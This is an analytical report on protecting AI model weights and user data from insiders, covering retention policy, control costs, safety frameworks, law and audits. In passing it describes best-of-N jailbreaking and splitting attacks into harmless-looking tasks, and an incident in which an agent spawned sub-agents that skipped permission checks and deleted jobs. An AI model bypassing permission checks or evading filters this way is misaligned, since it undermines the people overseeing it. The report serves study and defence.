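Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A filter can detect that one person is trying the same thing 300 times only if it retains earlier requests. Attackers can also split an espionage campaign into tasks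 that each look like ordinary programming.

Retaining user data can also protect customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions thieves who use a company's stolen login to misuse the model under its name, which is difficult to detect without comparing traffic over time. A person who reads a flagged conversation can also quickly clear an innocent customer.

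### The case for keeping nothing

The strongest objection to keeping prompts for 30 days is that a store of prompts from banks, hospitals and law firms would be one of the most valuable targets an AI company could create. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations, and only a small set of approved reviewers can open a flagged one. But someone has to administer the storage, and an intelligence service would know to try to recruit that person. If the company kept no conversations, there would be none for a recruit to copy or a court to demand.

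Many customers also have confidentiality duties. A lawyer, for example, may not be free to let a technology company's staff read a client's papers, however carefully the company chooses its staff. In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

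Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns of misuse without keeping business customers' data. Within weeks, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

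### Software that reads so that staff need not

Both companies now propose to have software examine stored conversations without giving their own employees access. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its system, Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only the category and severity. If OpenAI then restricts the account, the customer can appeal and choose to share the relevant text. The exception is images that may show child abuse, which OpenAI staff review by hand and the law requires OpenAI to report.

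*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November 2026. Customers of Anthropic's most capable models still have to keep 30 days of conversations, but they can keep them in their own cloud account. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the conversations periodically. The customer receives an alert with details, and Anthropic receives one without access to the text. "Zero retention" here means that Anthropic keeps nothing, though the data still exist and the customer's administrators may be able to read them. That is usually a smaller risk, since those administrators often have access to the original documents.

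Keeping alerts short also limits how much user data insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI could steal through them. An alert that can take 100 different values carries less than 7 bits. An employee who corrupted the scanning software to smuggle out one 5-kilobyte conversation would need about 6,000 alerts, or about 600 if the software first compressed the text to a tenth of its size, and the customer would probably notice that many.

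Neither arrangement hides a prompt while the model is working on it. OpenAI is testing a further step, called private inference, in which its own staff could not see prompts and answers even then. The OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques can strengthen safety as well as privacy, because customers can verify them instead of relying on a policy. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a particular concern for insider theft because anyone who can modify the scanning software can also change what it sends out.

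The remaining disagreement is about what happens after an alert. If someone has stolen a bank's login, the bank will want to investigate, and its security team can read everything it needs. A customer planning a cyberattack will receive the same alert and learn to be more careful, while the AI company will have only the alert's category and severity, with no evidence. The company can close the account and risk punishing an innocent business, or wait and risk letting the attack continue. The argument for letting a few approved people read the flagged text is still strong when the possible harm is very large and the customer is unknown, but it is weak when the customer is a bank that the company has vetted.

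Consumers have no security team to receive the alert, because the person who wrote the conversation is also the suspect. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers, but its new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic kept consumers' chats before June 2026 and did not change that. Consumers, who have the least power to negotiate, therefore still depend on masking, approvals and logs inside the company.

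## What the controls cost developers

Approvals, access limits and restricted interfaces take time from people who build or study models. Staff have to log in and wait for colleagues to approve requests, some research becomes slower or impossible, and people share less and trust each other less. The time spent logging in and waiting is easy to measure, but the harm to research and trust is much harder to measure and may well be greater.

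### An engineer's day

Suppose an engineer touches her security key 40 times in an eight-hour day, at 8 seconds a time. She spends 5 minutes and 20 seconds on this, or about 1% of her day. She also requests access three times and waits 20 minutes for each answer. If she can do nothing else while she waits, she loses an hour, or 12.5% of the day. These figures are invented, so they show only that waiting can take more time than logging in. The time lost to waiting depends heavily on how the company organises approvals.

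| Arrangement | Time lost to waiting | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Three requests, 20 minutes each, no other work possible | 60 minutes | 12.5% |
| The approver answers each request within 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.9% |
| The company has approved two of the three tasks in advance | 20 minutes | 4.2% |
| She does other work while waiting but loses 5 minutes each time picking up the thread | 15 minutes | 3.1% |
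| An interface handles two tasks without a request, and the approver answers the third in 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.6% |

Developers get quick answers only if an approver is on duty and has time to read their requests. If he takes five minutes to judge each one properly, the engineer's three requests take 15 minutes of his day, which the table doesn't include. Approving tasks in advance suits routine work such as restarting a server, but a thief can use a standing approval as easily as anyone else, so the company should limit it to tasks that reveal little. A good interface saves the most time because it prevents engineers from copying the weights through it, so colleagues don't have to check for that.

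Approval delays may also leave chips idle. If 10,000 AI chips sit unused after a fault while an engineer waits 20 minutes for permission to open a checkpoint, and each chip costs $2 an hour, the delay costs about $6,700. A developer in that position would save money by paying someone to approve requests around the clock.

### What studies of logins and approvals have found

Stronger logins can take less time than weaker ones. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis et al., 2016) describes how Google moved more than 50,000 employees to hardware keys. The keys cut the total time employees spent authenticating by nearly two-thirds compared with typing one-time codes. About 3% of logins with codes failed, and none with keys did. Google helped design the keys' standard and later sold keys itself, so it had an interest in a good result. The comparison was with codes, so it doesn't show how much extra time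 keys take at a company that previously used only passwords.

Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020) also found a modest burden in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, which analysed tens of millions of records from two public universities that had made a second login factor compulsory. More than one in twenty attempts at the extra step failed or ended with the user giving up, but the step took roughly as long as other compliance tasks at large organisations. Much of the burden came from systems that forgot a user's device, ended sessions early or required separate logins for several services, all of which an administrator can change. However, few university staff have to authenticate as often as an engineer who works with model weights all day.

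Code review gives a rough idea of how long approval takes, because many software companies already require a colleague to approve each change. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google in *Modern Code Review*. The median change took under four hours from start to final approval, and the researchers cited medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours for projects at other companies. Reviewing a code change usually takes longer than judging a request to open a file, so access approvals ought to be faster. A company that already reviews every change loses little time by adopting RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code.

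Programmers usually work on something else during a review, but switching tasks takes time. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded programming sessions. Programmers who were interrupted while editing a piece of code resumed editing within a minute only about 10% of the time. Short waits can therefore delay their work by more than the length of the waits themselves.

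### Research that becomes slower or impossible

Some controls limit which experiments people can run. An interpretability researcher might want the complete internal values that a model produces as it reads. At two megabytes per token, as in the earlier example, a quota of one gigabyte a month would let her export the values for 500 tokens, or about a page of text. She could analyse much more on the protected server, but a university colleague without access to it could not help her.

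The limits become stricter at RAND's higher security levels. At SL4, a developer must shrink the exposed parts of its systems until specialists can check what remains, often by hand. RAND says this "requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency than previous levels". The security team can refuse to weaken a protection for another department, and preventing leaks takes priority over the organisation's other goals. At SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the public service.

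RAND's experts disagreed most about the costliest of these measures, and their estimates of how beneficial, necessary or costly they would be varied widely. Averaging their opinions won't settle this, because an expert who thinks a measure is cheap but useless may reject it as firmly as one who thinks it is useful but ruinously expensive. Restricted interfaces may ease much of the conflict, so it makes sense to fund them before taking access away from researchers who use it.

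### What compartments do to research

Compartmentalisation, or dividing a project so that each person learns only the part they need, protects methods more than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made it the central principle of their scale for protecting algorithmic insights, and describe how it tightens from one level to the next:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, without any formal structure.
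- At level 3, the company defines compartments, gives them code words, keeps lists of who may enter and has members sign separate confidentiality agreements.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own machines. Staff may work remotely only from approved places, and they face rules on foreign travel, social media and reporting their relationships.
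- At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at the two lowest levels, a noticeable burden at level 3, and a fundamental change in how the organisation works at higher levels. They single out the ban on belonging to two compartments as especially hard for AI research, because researchers often must combine ideas from several areas.

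Dividing a project into compartments reduces how many pairs of researchers can discuss their work. Sixty researchers who may all talk to each other form 1,770 pairs. Splitting them into six compartments of ten leaves 270, a loss of 85%. Most of the lost conversations would never have happened or would have been useless, but nobody knows in advance which one would have solved a problem. In return, a dishonest researcher learns roughly one-sixth of the project instead of all of it.

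The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some evidence of both the costs and the benefits of restricting information. Its military director, Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own work required, but at the Los Alamos laboratory Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists discuss the whole problem at regular meetings. Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that technicians who had been running calculations without knowing their purpose worked almost ten times faster after he got permission to tell them. His account is a recollection from decades later and covers only one group. The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory who was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

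How much AI research would lose is largely a matter of opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their scale partly on interviews with eight experts and a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants, ten in person and ten by worksheet. They list only one participant with expertise in AI research, against four each in security engineering and security leadership, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than what researchers lose when they can't talk. Participants mostly agreed that strong measures would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally didn't deny the need for security. They disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense for a particular company.

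A developer can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Researchers could then still discuss ideas fairly freely, but very few of them could copy the model.

### What AI companies have reported

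The *Financial Times* revealed OpenAI's use of compartments in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. The Decoder reported that staff working on the o1 model, codenamed "Strawberry", could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it reports these complaints second-hand and gives no figure for the slowdown.

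Insider theft was probably part of the reason OpenAI tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company wanted to protect itself against corporate espionage. It also reports that OpenAI vetted staff more closely, which would make little sense if outside hackers were the only concern. But OpenAI reportedly moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that it had allegedly distilled from ChatGPT, and tenting doesn't stop distillation.

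Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger, more recent effort. From early April, the security team directed a company-wide push that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

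If all 150 engineers spent three months on this, Anthropic gave up 37.5 years of engineering work, not counting researchers' time or delayed features. A company with 300 engineers would lose the same amount every year if each spent an idle hour a day waiting for approvals. A large one-off effort can therefore take less engineering time than a badly designed rule that stays in force.

Anthropic said it made the changes because its new Mythos model could attract well-resourced attackers, its use of autonomous agents had outgrown older methods of control, and its infrastructure was expanding quickly. It did not cite theft by its own staff. The changes reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both measures also make insider theft harder, but only part of the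 burden they place on developers should be attributed to insider protection.

OpenAI slowed its research in August 2026. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of dangerous cyberattacks. On 7 August it told Axios that it would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

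Eleven days later, the company said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and reports that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold until engineers could move them to safer environments. Safety and alignment research moved first, which limits the harm security rules can do to safety work. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varied widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller ones.

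OpenAI took these steps to contain its models and prevent their misuse, and did not mention theft by employees. The delays show that a leading developer will accept serious disruption when it thinks a danger is close. But they are weak evidence of how much approvals or shorter access lists would slow developers, because most of the work went into isolating programs that run model-written code.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much extreme security reduces productivity. Its roadmap included a project to build small versions of its main working environments with isolated networks and other severe limits. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the project's first phase to work on broader security improvements. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype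 environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, but it published no figure. It said it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It had also put little effort into the physical controls, so the tests would miss much of the effect of guards, searches and a phone ban on researchers' daily work.

### Risk removed against work lost

A developer deciding whether to add a control has to compare the risk it removes with the work lost because of it. Both depend on the controls already in place. Suppose again that each person with access has a 0.01% chance of stealing the weights in a year. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the yearly chance of theft from 9.5% to 1.0%. If most of the other 900 hardly used their access, they might together lose 0.5% of their working time, or 4.5 person-years of work each year.

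Cutting the access list from 50 people to 20 lowers the chance of theft only from 0.5% to 0.2%. The 30 who lose access probably used it often, and if each loses a fifth of their working time, the company loses six person-years of work each year. That is more work than it lost by cutting the list from 1,000 to 100, and the reduction in risk is about one twenty-eighth as large. The smaller cut might still be worthwhile for a very dangerous model, but the case for it is much weaker.

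This way of thinking can mislead a developer that looks at only one route at a time. Further improvements to the login system may remove almost no risk if another copy of the weights is on an unguarded server. RAND advises most developers to put one security level properly in place before spending heavily on the next, because cost and effort rise sharply between levels. The exception is measures that take years, such as redesigning a data centre, because a company may have to start them long before it needs the result.

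### Why a company's sum differs from society's

Let Δp be the amount by which a control lowers the yearly probability of theft, L the company's own loss from a theft, and C the value of the work the control prevents. A company that counts only its own interests should adopt the control if:

Δp × L > C

Other people have a stake in the decision too. Let H be the harm that a theft does to them, and D the benefits they lose when the company's research slows down. Society gains from the control if:

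Δp × (L + H) > C + D

A control might cost a company $20 million a year in lost work and lower the chance of theft from 3% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the control would save it an expected $10 million, so the company would not adopt it. If the theft would also do $4 billion of harm to others, the total expected saving would rise to $50 million, and the control would benefit society overall unless the delay to the company's work cost other people more than $30 million.

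Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, analyzed how much a company should spend on security in its own interest. Under two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. With a 3% chance of losing $1 billion, the company should spend at most about $11 million a year. If it also had to pay for the $4 billion of harm to others, the limit would be about $55 million. Other assumptions can raise the limit, but a company that ignores harm to others will still tend to spend too little.

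H could be large for a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, because the victims may have no connection to the developer, but small for an ordinary trade secret. If a competitor uses a stolen method to win customers, the company's loss is partly the competitor's gain, so society loses less than L. The company's estimate of C can also exceed what the delay costs society, since customers who get a new feature from a rival may hardly notice the delay.

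Competition widens the gap because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals, and it counts those losses as part of C. If every developer accepted the same delay, none would fall behind the others, and C would be lower for each with the same protection. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between a company choosing safety over speed in its own decisions and pacing the whole industry, which it says requires coordination with government.

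### Whether strict rules backfire

People who can't do their jobs under a security rule may find a way around it, and some workarounds are more dangerous than what the rule forbids. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes clinicians who put polystyrene cups over sensors that would have logged them out when they walked away. Some medical teams had their most junior member keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. An engineer under a 60-second rule might do something similar. But the researchers set out to collect workarounds, so their examples don't show how common workarounds are or whether patients' records would have been safer without the rule.

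Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 office workers at two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* and concluded that people stop complying with security rules once the effort required passes a limit. The sample is small and the evidence is self-reported, but the finding suggests that an AI developer should drop rules that achieve little, because they use up effort that employees could put into more important ones.

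Forced password changes achieved little. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given one of a user's past passwords and a stolen file to test guesses against, they could work out a later password within seconds for 41% of the accounts, because many people changed only a digit or a symbol. NIST's guidelines now tell services not to require regular changes. The study is evidence that the rule did little good, but not that it did harm, since a thief with the old password would have got into every account if nobody had changed anything.

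None of these studies took place at an AI developer, where the most worrying shortcut is an extra copy of the weights. Suppose 100 people can read the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. The yearly chance of a theft is then 9.5%. The company cuts the list to 20 people, expecting the chance to fall to 2%. But a researcher who is tired of waiting for approval takes a copy she had kept and puts it on a shared server that 500 people can read. The chance of a theft is now about 39%, four times what it was before the cut.

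She could do this only because the company revoked her permission without making it difficult to keep or move a copy. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for software to enforce security rules instead of relying on staff to follow them. If she had always worked through an interface that never released the file, she would have had no copy to move, however annoyed she was. The argument that strict controls backfire therefore applies much more to rules that staff must choose to follow than to barriers that also block the workaround. Barriers can still lead to other workarounds, such as staff requesting far more access than a task needs or a colleague approving every request.

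A developer can test whether a new rule leads staff to work around it by introducing the rule to some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others. It can then compare how often people in each group use emergency access, share accounts or leave stray copies on the network. If stray copies increase only among the teams with the new rule, the developer should speed up approvals or improve the interface before tightening any other controls.

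## What companies promise, what laws require and who checks

The theft of a company's model weights or user data can harm people outside the company, but they have no say in its security. They depend on the company's promises, the law, and whether anyone independent can check. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their models. These frameworks usually mention theft of weights, but few specify which insiders the developer expects to stop.

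### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic has been the most explicit. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed "internal employees" among the groups that its ASL-3 security standard covered. But the footnote mentioned earlier excluded everyone who had or could request access to the systems that process weights. Someone who read only the main text would have thought the standard covered the engineers best placed to steal a model.

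Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy history (2026). The wider exclusion took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. In the weapons scenarios behind the standard, many people gain access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. In the scenarios about automated AI research, the danger was mostly sabotage by AI systems, which does not require stealing weights.

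The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the file or sells it to one buyer, but much weaker if the thief posts it online, as somebody did with LLaMA. A single employee could do this, and the developer could not undo the upload the way it can fix a jailbreak.

The exclusion may also cover people who have never worked for Anthropic. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critic argued that executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whose data centres Anthropic uses, might try to take the weights and succeed. A commenter who referred to "our RSP" replied that the May 2025 update had put this threat out of scope. On that reading, "insider" includes people at other companies whom Anthropic cannot vet or dismiss.

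### What the 2026 policy says about insiders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, no longer lists controls for future levels of capability. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with state attackers who use newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to protect against these attackers.

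The new policy is also much stronger on insiders. It recommends that once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. The restrictions would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". To protect against theft, the policy suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

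However, this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise does not apply when several companies are close in capability, which is when an engineer might most easily sell a secret to a rival. Anthropic separately promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections.

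Anthropic aims to have AI search its development records for insider threats by 1 January 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the monitoring could start only just in time. The company also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It added physical security at data centres to that list in October 2026.

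Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. This is a fair criticism of the policy as a way to hold the company accountable. But outsiders can see when Anthropic misses a published goal with a date, which they couldn't do with a vague commitment to "strong security".

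### The other frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each set out a position on security in 2025. The table compares those versions with Anthropic's current policy.

| Developer and framework | What it promises or recommends on theft | Which insiders that covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Only those without access to the systems that process weights, and unable to request it |
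| OpenAI, April 2025 | Security controls to a "High" standard for models with High capability | Includes measures such as least privilege, but sets no test of which insiders they must stop |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for those that could greatly speed up AI research | None at SL2, since RAND leaves insiders out of that level; some from SL3 |
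| Meta, February 2025 | Access only for a small group, with protections against hacking and exfiltration, for its riskiest models | Limits how many insiders there are, with no specific claim about those who remain |
| xAI, August 2025 | Protection against theft by a motivated non-state actor | Arguably an employee acting alone, but not one working for a government |

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its position easy to compare. Its recommendation for a model that helps with biological weapons does not cover insiders at all, though the company may well do more in practice. Meta's short access list would help more against opportunists than against spies.

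*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

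Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%. That category also includes safeguards on how people use a model, so the score doesn't measure insider protection specifically. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment appeared in writing, not how well the company carried it out, so a company with strong security but a vague document would score badly. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

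The study is more useful as evidence that outsiders can hold companies to few firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. If a framework does not specify who may copy the weights, nobody can show that the company broke it by letting too many people copy them.

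### What European law requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention weights or insiders, though an explanatory recital mentions model theft and access controls. The word "adequate" also leaves much open to interpretation.

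The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have to define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list must include "insider threats". The Code's appendix then names specific measures:

- Only people and software that need access to unreleased weights may have it. The company enforces this with multifactor authentication and audits the permissions at least every six months.
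- The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights.
- It limits the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface.
- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to the weights, and trains staff to recognise and report insider threats.

This is far more specific than Article 55, and it doesn't exclude employees who already have access. But it sets no maximum number of people who may be given it, and signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

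Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it must show in another way that its protection is adequate.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Late that month it asked for information about security practices. A request like this can reveal details a company would never publish, such as how many people are on an access list. But the Commission would need staff who can tell whether an answer describes good security or is only well written.

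### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders, including those with valid access. But the law sets no minimum standard for security, so a company could comply with a weak policy as long as it described the policy accurately.

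Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise of two-person approval for every copy.

California's rules on reporting incidents also have a gap. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee stole a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the company might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, unless the theft met another part of the definition. The European Code is stricter. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report to the EU's AI Office, though not to the public,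 within five days of learning about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could make California's approach more useful by comparing a company's published description with what it does, but they would not strengthen a weak description.

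Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine defences against insider theft, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse without breaking the law.

### What data-protection law requires

The laws on frontier AI mostly deal with models, so users have to rely on data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk. Companies must ensure that staff handle personal data only on instruction, and must by default process only the data each purpose needs. An employee who opens a user's conversations out of curiosity can therefore cause a reportable breach, even with a valid login. The company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell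 the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The regulation doesn't mention multifactor authentication or limit how many staff have access. The United States has no equivalent federal law covering all industries. In the Ring case, the Federal Trade Commission relied on its general power to act against unfair business practices.

### Counting the people with access

Suppose a developer announces that only 40 people can read its weights. An outsider who wants to check this first has to establish what the company counted. The 40 may be the people on a permission list. Another 12 administrators may be able to add themselves to the list, and 25 engineers may be able to change the code that runs on the server where the weights are decrypted. Then 77 people could reach the weights, even though the announcement was accurate. (These numbers are invented.)

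An auditor should therefore work from the permission system, tracing every chain of permissions that leads to the weights, including those held by automated accounts and cloud providers' staff. The company could then publish how many people have standing access, how many can request it, how many can change the rules, and how many requests the approvers refused. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, has more than 100 pages, about two of which are an appendix on the security of weights.

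### Sampling the log

An auditor can also pick past uses of the weights at random and check that each had a valid approval. If 5% of uses lacked one, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 6%. Sampling can show whether staff routinely ignore a rule, but it is unlikely to find a single theft.

The log also has to be complete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion alerted Anthropic, which believed the agent had simply made a mistake but could not confirm this without a monitoring record. An auditor who sampled only the log would have found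 nothing wrong. It is safer to start from a separate record, such as the traffic leaving the servers, and check whether the log accounts for it.

Companies already commission security audits, but a certificate's title shows little about who can copy the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a sampling-based audit of whether its controls worked and for tests by outside experts. Its 2026 policy promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether its weights were safe.

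### Giving a tester an employee's access

A red-team test, in which specialists play the attacker, is the most direct way to check a company's claim about insiders. Most of these tests start from outside the company. To test for insider theft, the company has to give the tester an ordinary researcher's laptop, security key and permissions, and tell almost nobody. The tester then tries to take out a decoy file as large as the real weights. The useful results are how much data left the network, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether an approver refused any of the tester's requests.

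In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to have outside experts simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. In a related test in early 2026, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Because the system monitors AI agents, the test is not evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights from people. It does show that a company can let an outsider attack its internal defences and then tell the public that the outsider succeeded.

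A failed attempt is harder to interpret. If five testers each try independently and all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers also have only a few weeks, while a real employee may have years to learn which colleague approves every request. A company that wants credit for passing such a test should publish how long it lasted and what access the tester had.

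### Learning from incidents

Incident reports describe real events rather than staged tests. After contractors misused an API key in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed how long the access route had been open and how quickly it had reacted. In the same report, according to The Next Web, it admitted that filters against biological weapons had been off for nearly a year on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's published policies.

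A count of incidents is a bad measure of security because companies that look harder find more of them. A newspaper that ranks companies by the number they admit will encourage them to look less. Reports are more useful if they say how the company found each incident, because one discovered through a tip or by accident is a worse sign than one an alarm caught in minutes.

### Whether publishing details helps thieves

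Companies often reply that an attacker would read anything they published. They have a point about some details. A thief could use the threshold that sets off an alarm, the names of approvers, or a list of machines that nobody monitors yet. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists ten security controls, including two-party approval, hardware keys and limits on outgoing data. It withholds caveats on six of them without saying which six. If two-party approval has an exception, knowing about it would help a spy.

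Customers and regulators would also like to know what was redacted, and readers of the public report can't tell whether the caveats are trivial. Redaction is also less effective against staff, who can often discover an exception by encountering it at work. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its policy from giving the full report to all staff with regular clearance to giving it to at least 200 employees. Even 200 is four times the number of people RAND would allow into the isolated network at SL3.

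Other figures would help a thief very little. Knowing that 60 people can request access doesn't reveal who they are, and someone trying to recruit an insider would learn more from job titles on LinkedIn. Knowing that 2% of requests are refused doesn't show anyone how to write a convincing one. Admitting that a security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders might encourage one, but Anthropic has said this publicly since 2025. Companies have good reason to keep unfixed weaknesses and detection methods secret, but little reason to withhold headcounts, test results or the scope of a promise.

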